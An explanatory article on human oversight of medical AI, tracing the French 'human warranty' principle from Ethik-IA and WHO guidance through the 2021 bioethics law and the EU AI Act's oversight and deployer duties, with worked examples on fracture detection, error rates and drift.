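# Human oversight of medical AI by committees of clinicians and patient representatives

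## How medical AI reaches patients and who answers for it

Human oversight of medical AI is any arrangement by which people can understand, question, correct or stop an AI system used in patient care. Most people will picture a doctor who reviews the software's output and accepts or rejects it. In a broader approach, called human warranty (in French, *garantie humaine*), clinicians and patients evaluate a system during development and keep evaluating it once it is in use. In practice, a committee does this evaluation. Committees take up time that hospitals are short of, and whether one is worth having depends on what the doctor and the authorities that let the product onto the market would miss without it.

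The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as an automated system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. Hospitals already have many such systems. *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2025 survey by the Fédération hospitalière de France (FHF), the federation of French public hospitals, in which 65% of the 110 public establishments that responded had AI in real use. The share among all public hospitals may well be lower, because hospitals with AI projects have more reason to answer a questionnaire about AI. But the figure leaves out tools that staff bring in themselves. Clubic, a French technology site, reports a separate survey in *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations des cabinets médicaux*, in which 32% of hospital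 staff said they used their own AI tools.

Management does not always know which AI tools are in use. France Assos Santé's *Résultats d’enquête* (2025), a survey of patient representatives by the French union of patients' associations, opens with the complaint that very many establishments use AI tools without properly informing their governing bodies or patients. This is the association's remark, not a finding of the survey, but it is consistent with the 32% figure.

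### Three examples

A tool that marks fractures works on a single image. For example, when a patient arrives in the emergency department with a swollen wrist, a radiographer takes an X-ray. The software scores each region of the image by how closely it resembles the fractures in the images it learned from, and draws a box around any region that scores above a set level. The doctor on duty then looks at the marked X-ray.

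A deterioration score estimates the chance that a hospital patient will become dangerously ill within, for example, the next twelve hours. Software calculates this from a stream of measurements, such as pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level and laboratory results, and alerts a nurse if the score passes a set level. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, list deterioration among the events that researchers have used machine learning to predict, and add that such models have not consistently beaten well-specified statistical ones. A deterioration alert is harder to check than a box on an X-ray, because nobody can see a risk by looking at the patient, and if the nurse acts and the patient stays well, the alert will look like a mistake.

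Software for consultation notes records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and passes the transcript to a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce plausible wording. The model drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. The draft may include an allergy the patient never mentioned or omit a symptom the patient described. Baydili and colleagues warn that fluent output can include unsupported or incorrect information and can change with the instructions and context.

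How any of these tools affects care depends a good deal on the people around it. Renner and colleagues distinguish software that helps a professional carry out an act, software that replaces a person in an administrative task, and software that compensates for care that nobody is available to give. A fracture tool can move between these categories within a day. In the afternoon, a radiologist reads the X-ray soon after the emergency doctor does, but at three in the morning a junior doctor may have only the tool for help.

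### Building and validating a system

The provider (the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market) may have built the fracture tool because it noticed that emergency doctors overlook small fractures. The deployer (the hospital, practice or professional that decides to use the system) has to ask whether it has that problem too. At a training session in June, FHF (2026) advised hospitals to start from what gets in the way of their staff, never from the technology. It also advised them to settle what gain they expect and how to measure it, and to check that the provider designed the system for that purpose. For example, a fracture detector will not help if an emergency department's main problem is the queue for the X-ray room.

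The provider next collects X-rays from hospitals, and radiologists label the fractures on them. During training, a program adjusts its internal numbers so that its scores match these labels as closely as possible. What the tool can do is limited by which X-rays were collected. If few are of children, whose growing bones look different on an X-ray, the tool can't be expected to read a child's wrist well.

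The next step is validation, a word with more than one meaning. *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023), by a working group of the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, uses "algorithmic validation" for tests on a computer with stored data. These include external validation, which uses independent data that is new to the model. "Clinical validation" means a study of the whole technology in the course of care, with a relevant comparison and an outcome that matters. Tests on stored X-rays can show that the tool's boxes land on the fractures, but it takes a clinical study to show that doctors who have the tool send fewer people home with an untreated broken wrist than doctors who lack it. Baydili and colleagues point out that high accuracy on past data does not establish this.

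### Reading the error figures

Providers report validation results using a few standard measures. Suppose 200 patients have a wrist X-ray and 20 of them have a fracture.

| | Fracture (20 patients) | No fracture (180 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool marks the X-ray | 18 | 18 (false positives) |
| Tool leaves it unmarked | 2 (false negatives) | 162 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 162 of 180, or 90%. A false positive is a flag on a patient without the condition, and a false negative is a patient with the condition whom the system misses.

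Half of the 36 X-rays that the tool marks show no fracture, even though both percentages are high. This happens because there are so many more healthy patients that a tenth of them equals nine tenths of the injured. The share of wrong marks grows as the condition gets rarer. In a practice where 10 patients in 200 have a fracture, the same tool will mark 9 true fractures and 19 healthy wrists, so about two marks in three are wrong, although sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

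Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which a system raises an alert or calls a result positive. If the provider lowers it, the tool might catch 19 of the 20 fractures but also flag 36 of the 180 healthy wrists, which raises sensitivity to 95% and lowers specificity to 80%. One more patient gets the right treatment at once, while eighteen more healthy patients get a second look and perhaps a scan or splint they do not need. Whether that is worthwhile is a judgment that depends on how bad a missed fracture is and how busy the department is.

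These figures also go out of date. Drift is a change in a system's performance over time because patients, equipment, practice or the software have changed. Suppose the hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose images differ slightly from those in the training collection, and the tool now finds 15 of 20 fractures. Its sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 75%, although nobody changed the software. The screen still shows boxes on some images and none on others, so the hospital will notice the drop only if someone later finds out which patients really had a fracture and counts how many the tool found.

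### From market clearance to withdrawal

In the European Union, a provider generally needs a CE mark, the sign that a product meets the Union's requirements, before it can sell software as a medical device. For most diagnostic software, it must first satisfy a notified body, a certification organisation that a national authority designates and supervises. But a hospital that builds a device for its own patients can, under strict conditions, use it without a CE mark, which makes the hospital both provider and deployer. Note-drafting software may not count as a medical device, depending on what its provider intends it for. The Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), the French authority that assesses care and certifies hospitals, acknowledged in *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d’IA en contexte de soins* (2025) that some AI systems also fall outside its own evaluation, so users may not know how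 well they perform or where their limits lie.

In the February 2026 draft of a guide by HAS and the data protection authority CNIL, Renner and colleagues state that a hospital must still monitor an AI system locally and continuously after it receives a CE mark. HAS and CNIL adopted the final version on 18 November. Its eleven sheets cover the stages from purchase to withdrawal, and according to Frapin (2026), in *IA en santé*, the guide clarifies existing rules without adding obligations.

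When a hospital buys a system, it can require the provider to put what it knows about the system in writing. The draft lists what the contract should contain, including the intended use, the origin of the training data, the sensitivity and specificity and the setting in which the provider measured them, the known biases, and the patients for whom nobody has validated the system. The contract should include limits such as "not for patients under 18", because a doctor at the bedside has no other way of learning them.

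The hospital next tests the tool locally, because performance can fall when a tool moves to a new institution or population. It may run the tool on its own past X-rays, try silent evaluation, or do both. In silent evaluation, the tool works on live patient data, but the staff providing care do not see its outputs.

In routine use, the treating clinician takes over oversight and, Clubic reports, must validate every decision made with the tool's help under the final guide. The draft addresses liability more directly, stating that France has no special regime for professionals who use AI and that they remain fully responsible for an act even when a system assisted them. For ordinary care, clearly informing the patient is generally enough, but a doctor who wants software to record the consultation must ask for the patient's agreement first. Doctors in independent practice report serious incidents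 involving software that counts as a medical device directly to the French medicines agency, the ANSM.

The provider will eventually update the system. The error figures in the contract describe the old version, and the new one may be more accurate on hips but less accurate on wrists. Partly for this reason, Renner and colleagues want every hospital to keep an inventory of its AI systems, with version numbers and a named person for each, and to revise it at least once a year. ITU's working group asks for continued monitoring of safety and effectiveness after deployment, and for algorithmic audits, which are investigations into what caused a particular error or injury.

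Withdrawal gets the least attention of all the steps. A hospital may stop using the tool because it has drifted, a better one exists or the provider has gone out of business, and by then its doctors may have come to rely on it. In the public consultation on the draft, CNIL (2026) included a recommendation to involve everyone concerned when a hospital uninstalls a system. The final guide also advises doctors to get a contract clause that lets them recover their data if they leave the supplier.

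### Three activities under one name

"Oversight" covers at least three different activities along this path, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

The treating clinician checks the AI's output for a single patient. She can examine the patient, for instance by pressing on an injured wrist and asking where it hurts, and can overrule the AI immediately, but her decision applies only to that patient.

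A regulator, which here includes a notified body, clears products for the market. It can keep a bad system off the market altogether, which no clinician can do. But it bases its decision on evidence that the provider has assembled, mostly from other hospitals and before general use. After clearance, it depends heavily on people to report what goes wrong.

A committee reviews a system across many patients, in the place where they receive care. A hospital AI committee approves and monitors all the systems in one organisation. In a human warranty committee, clinicians, patient representatives and the supplier together review cases handled by a single system. Many deployers have neither kind of committee. Renner and colleagues suggest a multidisciplinary committee for large hospitals and a single AI officer for middle-sized ones. They require no formal structure for a doctor in independent practice,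 who is then the deployer, the user and the only overseer.

The drifting fracture tool shows where a committee might be useful. The tool missed two fractures among 200 patients when the regulator cleared it, and now it misses five. Five doctors may see those patients on five different nights, and each sees one unmarked X-ray and has no reason to think about the other four. Comparing all 200 cases would reveal the change, but a hospital engineer with a spreadsheet could do that without a committee. A committee might be more useful for setting the threshold, because an emergency doctor, a radiologist and a patient can look at the same counts and reasonably want different things.

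When a clinician checks each output and a regulator has cleared the product, a committee of clinicians and patient representatives adds something only if it finds problems they miss or makes choices that neither is in a position to make. It also needs enough power for its conclusions to change what happens to patients.

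## The human warranty as a principle of oversight by clinicians and patients

Such a committee is based on the principle of human warranty, which the World Health Organization (WHO) says "implies evaluation by patients and clinicians in the development and deployment of AI technologies". The definition comes from WHO's June 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI, which ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022) reprints. People apply the principle by setting up points of human supervision upstream and downstream of the algorithm. Professionals, patients and designers discuss together which points are critical. The aim is to keep the algorithm medically effective, open to questioning and ethically responsible as it develops. WHO also wants partnership with the wider public, for instance through consultation and debate, and final validation by a regulator or other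 supervisory authority.

For the fracture tool, an upstream point might be a meeting before training where radiologists and patients ask the provider why so few of the training X-rays show children. A downstream point might be a review of the fractures the tool missed in its first six months in the emergency department. Patients evaluate the tool at both points. A hospital that only told patients about the tool, or only asked them to agree to its use, would not meet the definition.

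In its definition, WHO does not mention a committee or specify how often the evaluation should take place, how many patients should take part, or whether they can stop anything. A provider that invited two patients to a design workshop and two more to an annual meeting could therefore claim to have applied human warranty, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

### A matter of responsibility

WHO organises its guidance around six principles: autonomy; well-being, safety and the public interest; transparency; responsibility and accountability; inclusiveness and equity; and AI that is responsive and sustainable. It places human warranty under responsibility and accountability. It covers doctors overruling a machine under autonomy, where it calls for people to stay in full control of medical decisions. Human warranty is therefore distinct from a doctor's check on each output.

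Responsibility, in WHO's sense here, concerns the whole system. People must ensure that an AI system can perform its task and that its users work under appropriate conditions. A doctor reading one X-ray can do neither, and a hospital can't meet this duty by reminding its doctors that they answer for their own decisions. Under the ITU text, institutions must take responsibility for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even when nobody can explain in detail how an algorithm reached its result.

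The word "warranty" may mislead, because WHO's human warranty does not promise a repair or refund as a product warranty does. When an AI system harms a patient, WHO wants prompt redress, including compensation, sanctions and a guarantee of non-repetition, but it treats this separately, under accountability. It also acknowledges that most countries have not settled how to divide the blame between manufacturers and clinical users. Dequesnes (2021), in the legal commentary *Regard européen sur le guide de l’OMS pour l’éthique et la gouvernance*, concluded that the guidance would have tangible effects only if governments responded with legislation, particularly on liability. She expected patients to have trouble proving a defect or a fault, because the product is complex and so many people are involved in it. A committee's minutes might help such a patient, but they would not determine who has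 to pay compensation.

The WHO guidance also supports patient participation under inclusiveness and equity. It asks that the people who will use a system or be affected by it take an active part in designing and evaluating it, and that they be sufficiently diverse. One of its examples is a skin-cancer system that was trained on images of one skin colour and may be inaccurate on others. Two patients who both have that skin colour could evaluate the system and miss the problem.

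### Gruson, Ethik-IA and the ethics committee

The principle comes from David Gruson, who taught law at Paris-Descartes University and founded Ethik-IA, a group of researchers and health professionals. In February 2018, Ethik-IA presented five "keys" for regulating AI and robots in health care. Gruson reprinted them in *Ethics and artificial intelligence in healthcare, towards positive regulation* (2019): information and consent for the patient, human warranty, rules graded by the sensitivity of the data, help for professions whose work will change, and independent external supervision.

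This version of the human warranty had two parts. The first was regular checks, some targeted and some random, on the care options that an AI system proposed. Using both kinds makes sense because random checks show how often the system errs, while targeted checks show which kinds of case, such as children's wrists, it gets wrong. The other part was a second opinion from a human doctor, by telemedicine if necessary, whenever a patient or professional asked for one.

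Gruson suggested that a *collège de garantie humaine*, or human warranty committee, could do the checking for a hospital or a region. Doctors, other care professionals and patient representatives would review medical records and what the algorithm had advised or decided, to make sure that its development stayed medically effective and ethically responsible. He did not list the supplier as a member or tie each committee to a single system. WHO's definition contains almost the same phrase, probably not by coincidence, since WHO names Gruson among the observers of its expert group. But WHO left out the committee and the second opinion, and it added upstream oversight, whereas Gruson's checks start when a system is already advising on patients.

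Gruson thought most of the five keys could work under existing rules, and that parliament needed only to widen the doctor's duty to inform and to introduce human warranty as a principle. He preferred to define the principle in general terms, so that professionals and patients could decide how to apply it. When a mission of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, heard him during the 2018–19 session, the member who welcomed him described Ethik-IA as seeking a third way between overprotection and deregulation.

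The national ethics committee, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), took up the term in opinion 129 of September 2018, its contribution to the coming revision of the bioethics law. CCNE proposed that the law guarantee human supervision of every use of digital technology in health. Anyone who wished should also be able, at any time, to reach a human being who could give them all the information about their care. This proposal is broader than Gruson's version because it also covers technology such as online booking systems. It is also less demanding, because a person who passes on information need not reconsider what the machine advised. Although CCNE wanted the principle in statute, it asked for as little binding law as possible. It said that rules which blocked digital technology would be unethical, and suggested soft law under the general supervision of HAS.

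A later CCNE opinion, no. 141, is about AI in medical diagnosis. In July 2019, the Prime Minister asked the national pilot committee on digital ethics to examine the subject. It concerned bioethics as much as digital ethics, so the two committees worked on it together. CCNE (2023) published the opinion in January 2023, seventeen months after the bioethics law, so it could affect how people applied the law but not the wording of the law's article on AI.

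### What happened to the bill

In September 2019, a special committee of the Assemblée nationale heard Gruson alongside a computer scientist and the vice-president of the national medical council. Its chair, Agnès Firmin Le Bodo, said the bill would be the first bioethics law to deal with AI. According to the abstract of *Vers la régulation de l’intelligence artificielle par la garantie humaine*, an interview with Gruson about the bill, the bill's article on AI introduces human warranty in two forms: information for the patient and human intervention in how the AI works.

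Parliament kept the information requirement and dropped most of the rest. In June 2020 it adopted *Amendement no 1469* (Berta, 2020), proposed by the bill's rapporteur, the member who steers a bill through the house. The amendment required a record of what an algorithm had done and which data it had used, but the final law contains no such duty. A later committee can hardly review old cases if nobody kept the system's outputs.

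By the spring of 2021, the bill also stated that nobody could base a medical decision on an algorithm alone. Berta (2021), in *Amendement no 1042*, deleted that sentence, and his explanatory note lists the deletion as an aim but gives no reason for it. Isaac-Sibille (2021), in *Amendement no 418*, wanted to remove the requirement to inform patients "beforehand", which in his view clashed with how several health professions organise their work. His amendment lapsed, but the word does not appear in the final text.

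The public debate was about access to assisted reproduction, and the article on AI received very little attention outside parliament. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Derrière la PMA se cache l'IA* reports that only about ten of the 1,844 amendments concerned that article.

### Article L. 4001-3, clause by clause

The Assemblée nationale adopted the final text on 29 June 2021, the day after WHO published its guidance. The President promulgated it on 2 August as *Loi no 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021 relative à la bioéthique* (Journal officiel, 2021). Article 11 of the bill became Article 17 of the law, which adds a four-clause Article L. 4001-3 to the public health code.

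Under Clause I, a health professional who decides to use, for prevention, diagnosis or care, a medical device with an algorithm trained on massive data must make sure that the patient has been informed of this and, where relevant, told the resulting interpretation. This covers a fracture detector, but not a risk score that doctors work out from a fixed formula. Software for consultation notes may not count as a medical device at all. The clause does not require the patient's consent, and it does not prevent a doctor from first mentioning the tool after treatment has started.

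Under Clause II, the other professionals concerned must be told that the patient's care involved such a device, and must have access to the patient data it used and to its results. The surgeon who sees the patient the next morning can therefore ask to see the box that the tool drew.

Under clause III, an algorithm's designers must make sure that its users can get an explanation of how it works. The users are mainly professionals, so the clause does not entitle patients who don't operate the tool to their own explanation. It also sets no standard for a good explanation, so a heat map over the X-ray and a two-page description of the training method might both qualify.

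Clause IV requires the health minister to consult HAS and CNIL, then issue an order specifying which devices the article covers and how professionals may use them.

### Whether the law enacted human warranty

Supporters say that Article 17 writes human warranty into the code, and Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin* reported the same. In that article, the lawyer Cécile Théard-Jallu said the idea is that in medicine, people keep control of the machine and remain central to the decision.

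Article L. 4001-3 does not use the term "garantie humaine". It does not create a committee, provide for evaluation by patients or clinicians, establish any point of supervision, or give anyone a right to a second opinion. The sentence closest to Théard-Jallu's summary barred decisions by algorithm alone, but parliament removed it.

| | Review of the system across patients | What one patient can ask for |
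|---|---|---|
| Ethik-IA, February 2018 | Regular checks, targeted and random | A second opinion from a human doctor |
| Opinion 129, September 2018 | Human supervision, with no method given | A person who can explain their care |
| WHO, June 2021 | Evaluation by patients and clinicians, upstream and downstream | Nothing within human warranty itself |
| Article L. 4001-3, August 2021 | None | To know about the device and, where relevant, its interpretation |

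Supporters can reply that nobody can supervise a system without knowing that it is in use, seeing its results and having some grasp of how it works, and that the first three clauses provide for all of this. But these are preconditions for supervision, and a hospital could satisfy them all without anyone ever comparing two cases. *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé*, a French dissertation, similarly concludes from interviews with seven designers of AI tools and health professionals that the principle as it stands is necessary but insufficient, notably on responsibility. Seven interviews are too few to show what the profession thinks, but the finding on responsibility is awkward for the principle because WHO placed the principle under that heading.

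WHO overstated the French law too. The ITU text credits it with standards that require evaluation by patients and clinicians at critical points, and dates its endorsement to 2019. The only reference for this is an Institut Pasteur article of September 2019, when the law was still a bill. WHO also credits the law with "a secure national platform for the collection and processing of health data", which repeats a proposal in opinion 129 almost word for word. WHO seems to have mistaken what the ethics committee asked for for what parliament passed. The guidance is therefore poor evidence that any country has enacted human warranty, and citing it in support of the French law is circular.

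### The order and the guide

Clause IV is the only part of the law that might still have led to a committee, since it lets a minister decide how professionals may use a device, and the minister could conceivably require some review of that use. In February 2026, four and a half years after the law was promulgated, officials were still drafting the implementing texts. It is unclear whether the minister has signed an order since then.

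The duty to inform patients already applies, even without an order. In an April leaflet, HAS (2026) told patients that professionals must inform them when using AI tools in their care. In *Intelligence artificielle en santé, bien l’utiliser et bien se protéger*, the legal department of the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP) bases the same duty on Article L. 4001-3. Without an order, it remains uncertain exactly which devices the article covers.

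Meanwhile HAS and CNIL consulted the public on their draft guide from 5 March to 16 April, according to AP-HP's *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026). The guide cannot replace the order, because it adds no obligations, but it may still have some force. Renner and colleagues graded the draft's recommendations, and those graded "standard", which most establishments should follow, can serve as a reference in an audit, a certification or a lawsuit. HAS has also included two criteria on AI in hospital certification since September 2025. A large hospital may therefore come to feel that it needs a committee even though no statute requires one, which is roughly the soft law that Gruson and CCNE had in mind in 2018.

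### The argument for a mixed group

If French law does not require a standing group of clinicians and patients, the case for one has to rest on its merits. Pieced together from Gruson's proposal and WHO's guidance, it goes like this:

1. Some failures of an AI system appear only when people use it.
2. A treating clinician sees single cases, not patterns across them.
3. Some choices in the design of a system depend on values that patients hold.
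4. Therefore, a standing group of clinicians and patients should review the system.

Failures often "appear in use" only because nobody looked for them earlier, which is a reason to doubt the first premise. A provider that tested its tool on children's X-rays, for example, would not have to learn about children from the emergency department. But testing before deployment can't expose every failure. A silent evaluation cannot show what staff will do with the outputs, so it would miss nurses who stop answering a deterioration alert after forty false alarms. To find out how much the premise supports, researchers could take the faults that hospitals discovered after deployment and check whether a careful test on the same hospital's data would have exposed each one. If it would have exposed nearly all of them, the money should go into testing.

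The second premise is partly arithmetic. Suppose that each of ten emergency doctors sees four patients with a broken wrist every month and later learns which fractures the tool missed. A doctor will see at least one miss in about a third of months if the tool's sensitivity is 90%, and in about two thirds of months if it drops to 75%. She can therefore learn very little from a single bad month. Together, the ten doctors see 40 fractures a month, of which the tool misses about 4 at 90% sensitivity and about 10 at 75%. They would see eight or more misses in roughly one month in 24 before the drop and four months in five after it.

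A spreadsheet can count the errors of any drifting tool, so a committee has an advantage only with patterns that nobody thought to record. For example, someone who reads through the missed cases might notice that many patients were in too much pain to lay the wrist flat, which no column in the spreadsheet would show. Hospitals could test this by giving several departments the same tool, with some receiving only monthly error counts and others also reviewing cases. They could then compare how soon each department notices a fault and whether it finds the cause.

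The third premise applies to more than the choice of threshold. WHO raises the case of a system that warns people of an illness for which they have no accessible or affordable treatment. A radiologist does not know better than a patient whether to give that warning. WHO also notes that making an algorithm fully explainable may reduce its accuracy, and reasonable patients could differ on how much accuracy an explanation is worth. A critic could accept that values matter but deny that two or three committee members can represent everyone else's. A survey would reach more patients, and clinicians could ask the affected patient directly at the bedside. It would not be hard to test whether patient members help a committee reflect patients' values. Researchers could explain a choice of threshold to several hundred patients, ask what they would choose, and put the same question to a group of clinicians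 and to a mixed committee. If the clinicians' answers are as close to the patients' as the committee's are, patient members need some other justification.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a further step. If they are true, someone should watch the system in use, someone should pool the cases, and there should be some way to learn what patients want. A quality department could do the first two, and a survey could do the third. The argument for having the same people meet regularly is that these tasks depend on one another. Suppose a software update makes the fracture tool better for adults and worse for children. The pooled cases will show this, but whether to keep the update depends on how harmful the missed fractures are and on what people think is fair to children. The answer may change with the next update.

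The best objection to this step comes from WHO, which warns of situations in which "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". A doctor may check less carefully because a committee exists, while the committee assumes that the doctor is checking and the provider says that both are responsible. Committees may also be slow to question whether a system should be used at all. Privacy International, a campaigning organisation that had reviewed the guidance at WHO's request, argued in *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance* that more remained to be done to challenge the assumption that AI will necessarily turn out well. A committee set up to keep one system working properly is likely to share that assumption.

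Researchers could address both worries by comparing hospitals that have a mixed committee with hospitals that do the same monitoring under one named person with the authority to act. Minutes and attendance lists would not be enough for this, so researchers would need to record how long each hospital takes to correct or withdraw a faulty system and how many patients are harmed in the meantime.

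## What current law requires: a supervising person or a committee

Legislators have mostly assigned oversight to individuals rather than committees. The EU's AI Act requires hospitals to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems, EU data protection law restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and British and American rules give similar tasks to individual professionals. None of these rules requires a hospital to set up a committee that includes patients, but some of the duties they create are hard for one person to carry out.

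### Which medical systems count as high-risk

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and medical software can fall into that category in two ways. One is through Annex I, a list of product laws that includes the medical device rules. Under Annex I, an AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if a notified body has to assess it, according to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026). A fracture detector will normally meet both conditions.

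The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. According to Renner and colleagues, it includes software that ranks emergency calls, sorts patients arriving at an emergency department, or helps public authorities decide who is eligible for health services.

It is disputed whether software that writes consultation notes is a medical device. Some assessments have concluded that it is not if it only produces a first draft for the doctor to check. Legal 500 describes a push towards treating it as a device, and even as one that needs assessment by a notified body. If that view prevails, a general practitioner who buys such software will take on the duties of a deployer of high-risk AI.

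### What the provider must make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the article as it stood on 27 July 2026, deals mainly with design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, and these must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider must enable the people who oversee the system to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

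- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it;
- interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing that a box on an X-ray means a score above the threshold and not a certain fracture;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or override its output;
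- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The duty about automation bias is the weakest of these. A provider could try to meet it with an on-screen warning, but a doctor who has read the warning may still accept a wrong box.

Monitoring is the hardest duty for a single doctor, who sees too few cases to notice drift, so at least one overseer needs to see the pooled cases. Article 14 doesn't require one person to do everything, so an emergency doctor could override outputs while an engineer counts the misses.

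It is also unclear how an inspector would test whether oversight is effective. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. With a checklist, an inspector might confirm that the fracture tool has an off switch and a warning about automation bias. In an experiment, researchers might add wrong boxes to X-rays and count how many of them doctors reject. The same tool could pass the checklist but fail the experiment. The word "effectively" in Article 14 supports using an experiment, but the article does not prescribe a test.

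### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital, as the deployer, to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Taken seriously, those four words rule out some common arrangements. A junior doctor alone at night with the fracture tool may not be competent to spot the fractures it misses. A nurse who has to call a doctor for every deterioration alert, even one she can see is wrong, lacks authority. A radiologist who has thirty seconds for each image arguably lacks support, although the article doesn't define support or mention time.

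The hospital must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. Suspension is a stronger power than overriding an output because it also protects later patients. Someone in the hospital therefore needs the authority to switch the system off for everybody, which few treating clinicians have.

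Hospitals must keep any system-generated logs they control for at least six months. This partly makes up for the record-keeping duty that the French parliament dropped from its bioethics law. But if a committee met only once a year to review old cases, a hospital that kept logs for just the minimum period could already have deleted half the logs generated since the committee's last meeting.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, they must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific harms those groups could face, and how people will oversee it. They must also plan what to do if those harms occur, including internal governance and a way for people to complain. They then send the results to the market surveillance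 authority and update the assessment when circumstances change.

In health care, the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only for systems listed in Annex III. The duty applies to public bodies and to private ones that provide public services, and Recital 96 of the Act gives health care as an example of such a service. A public hospital must therefore carry out the assessment for software that sorts emergency patients, but not for a fracture detector that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Even if the detector missed far more fractures in children than in adults, the hospital would not have to write down in advance that children are at risk.

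Member states may be able to close this gap. The article *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum and that national authorities can demand closer scrutiny from public-sector deployers. The Act's duties on providers, by contrast, are fully harmonised. If this is right, France could make its public hospitals consult patients before deploying a system, but it would have much less room to make providers consult patients before selling one.

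### Whether the Act contains human warranty

Supporters of human warranty often cite Article 14 as European recognition of the principle. The Act matches WHO's definition in its timing, with supervision both upstream and downstream, because the provider must plan for oversight before the sale and the hospital must monitor afterwards. That is more than Article L. 4001-3 of the French code contains.

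The law fits a committee less well on the question of who supervises. Articles 14 and 26 refer to "natural persons", a legal term for human beings as opposed to companies. The plural could cover a committee, but it could equally cover a rota of doctors who never meet. Article 14 does require more than one person for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but no similar rule applies to a diagnosis. At least two competent people must separately verify a biometric match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for the police and border control.

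None of the three articles gives patients a role except as people whom a system may affect. Article 26 mentions representatives of workers, whom an employer must inform before it uses a high-risk system on its staff, but not representatives of patients. Recital 96 comes closest to patient participation. Under it, deployers could involve representatives of the affected groups in the assessment under Article 27. This creates no duty, because a recital only helps to interpret a law and the word "could" makes involvement optional.

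The Act permits a committee. Article 26 leaves a hospital free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures identified by the provider. A provider could also make a committee compulsory for its customers. If the instructions for the fracture tool required radiologists and patients at each hospital to review missed fractures every three months, a hospital would have to comply, because Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions. Providers have little commercial reason to include such a requirement, since a competitor's tool without the meetings would be cheaper to run.

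A hospital with a committee would still need someone to supervise the AI during patient care, because overseers must be able to override its output in any particular situation. A committee that meets every three months can't do that for a patient waiting with a swollen wrist.

The Act requires human oversight, and human warranty is one way of providing part of it, so the claim that the Act contains human warranty is true only in a weak sense. A hospital can comply fully without setting up a committee or consulting patients.

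### When the duties begin

These duties do not yet apply because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, delayed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* identifies the package as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. The amended *Article 113* gives separate dates for the two routes into the high-risk category.

| System | Route | Articles 14 and 26 apply from | Article 27 assessment |
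|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture detector assessed by a notified body | Annex I | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Software that sorts emergency patients | Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes, in a public hospital |
| Note-drafting software, if it is not a medical device | Neither | Not applicable | No |

The date for medical devices is therefore 2 August 2028. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply in any case, by August 2030 according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a research organisation. So a private clinic might use an old fracture detector for years without Article 14 applying to it.

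The duties might also change before they begin. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of the medical device rules that would also amend the AI Act, moving the device regulations from Section A of Annex I to Section B (German Medical Association, 2026). Most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly to products in Section B. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the Commission would instead have to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it wrote detailed rules under the device regulation.

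The German doctors asked legislators either to delete the change or to copy the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, together with Article 26, into the device rules. They had reason to name Article 26, which requires hospitals to assign competent overseers. Device law is mainly about manufacturers, so that duty might be left out, even though the design requirements in Article 14 could fit in fairly easily.

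The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the device manufacturers' association, reports that during the Omnibus negotiations Parliament wanted to integrate the AI requirements fully into the laws for each sector, but the Council, which represents the member states, wanted parallel requirements and prevailed. Under the deal of May 2026, only machinery left the Act's direct scope. For devices, Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* describes a more limited mechanism that lets the Commission reduce AI requirements that the device rules already cover.

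The revision of the device rules has reopened the matter. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, as reported in Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write AI rules tailored to devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and on human oversight of high-risk devices, which would partly meet the German doctors' concern. It asks for patient organisations to have a structured role in the Medical Device Coordination Group, which issues guidance on the device rules. This would give patients a say in guidance for the whole Union, but not in how individual hospitals use a system.

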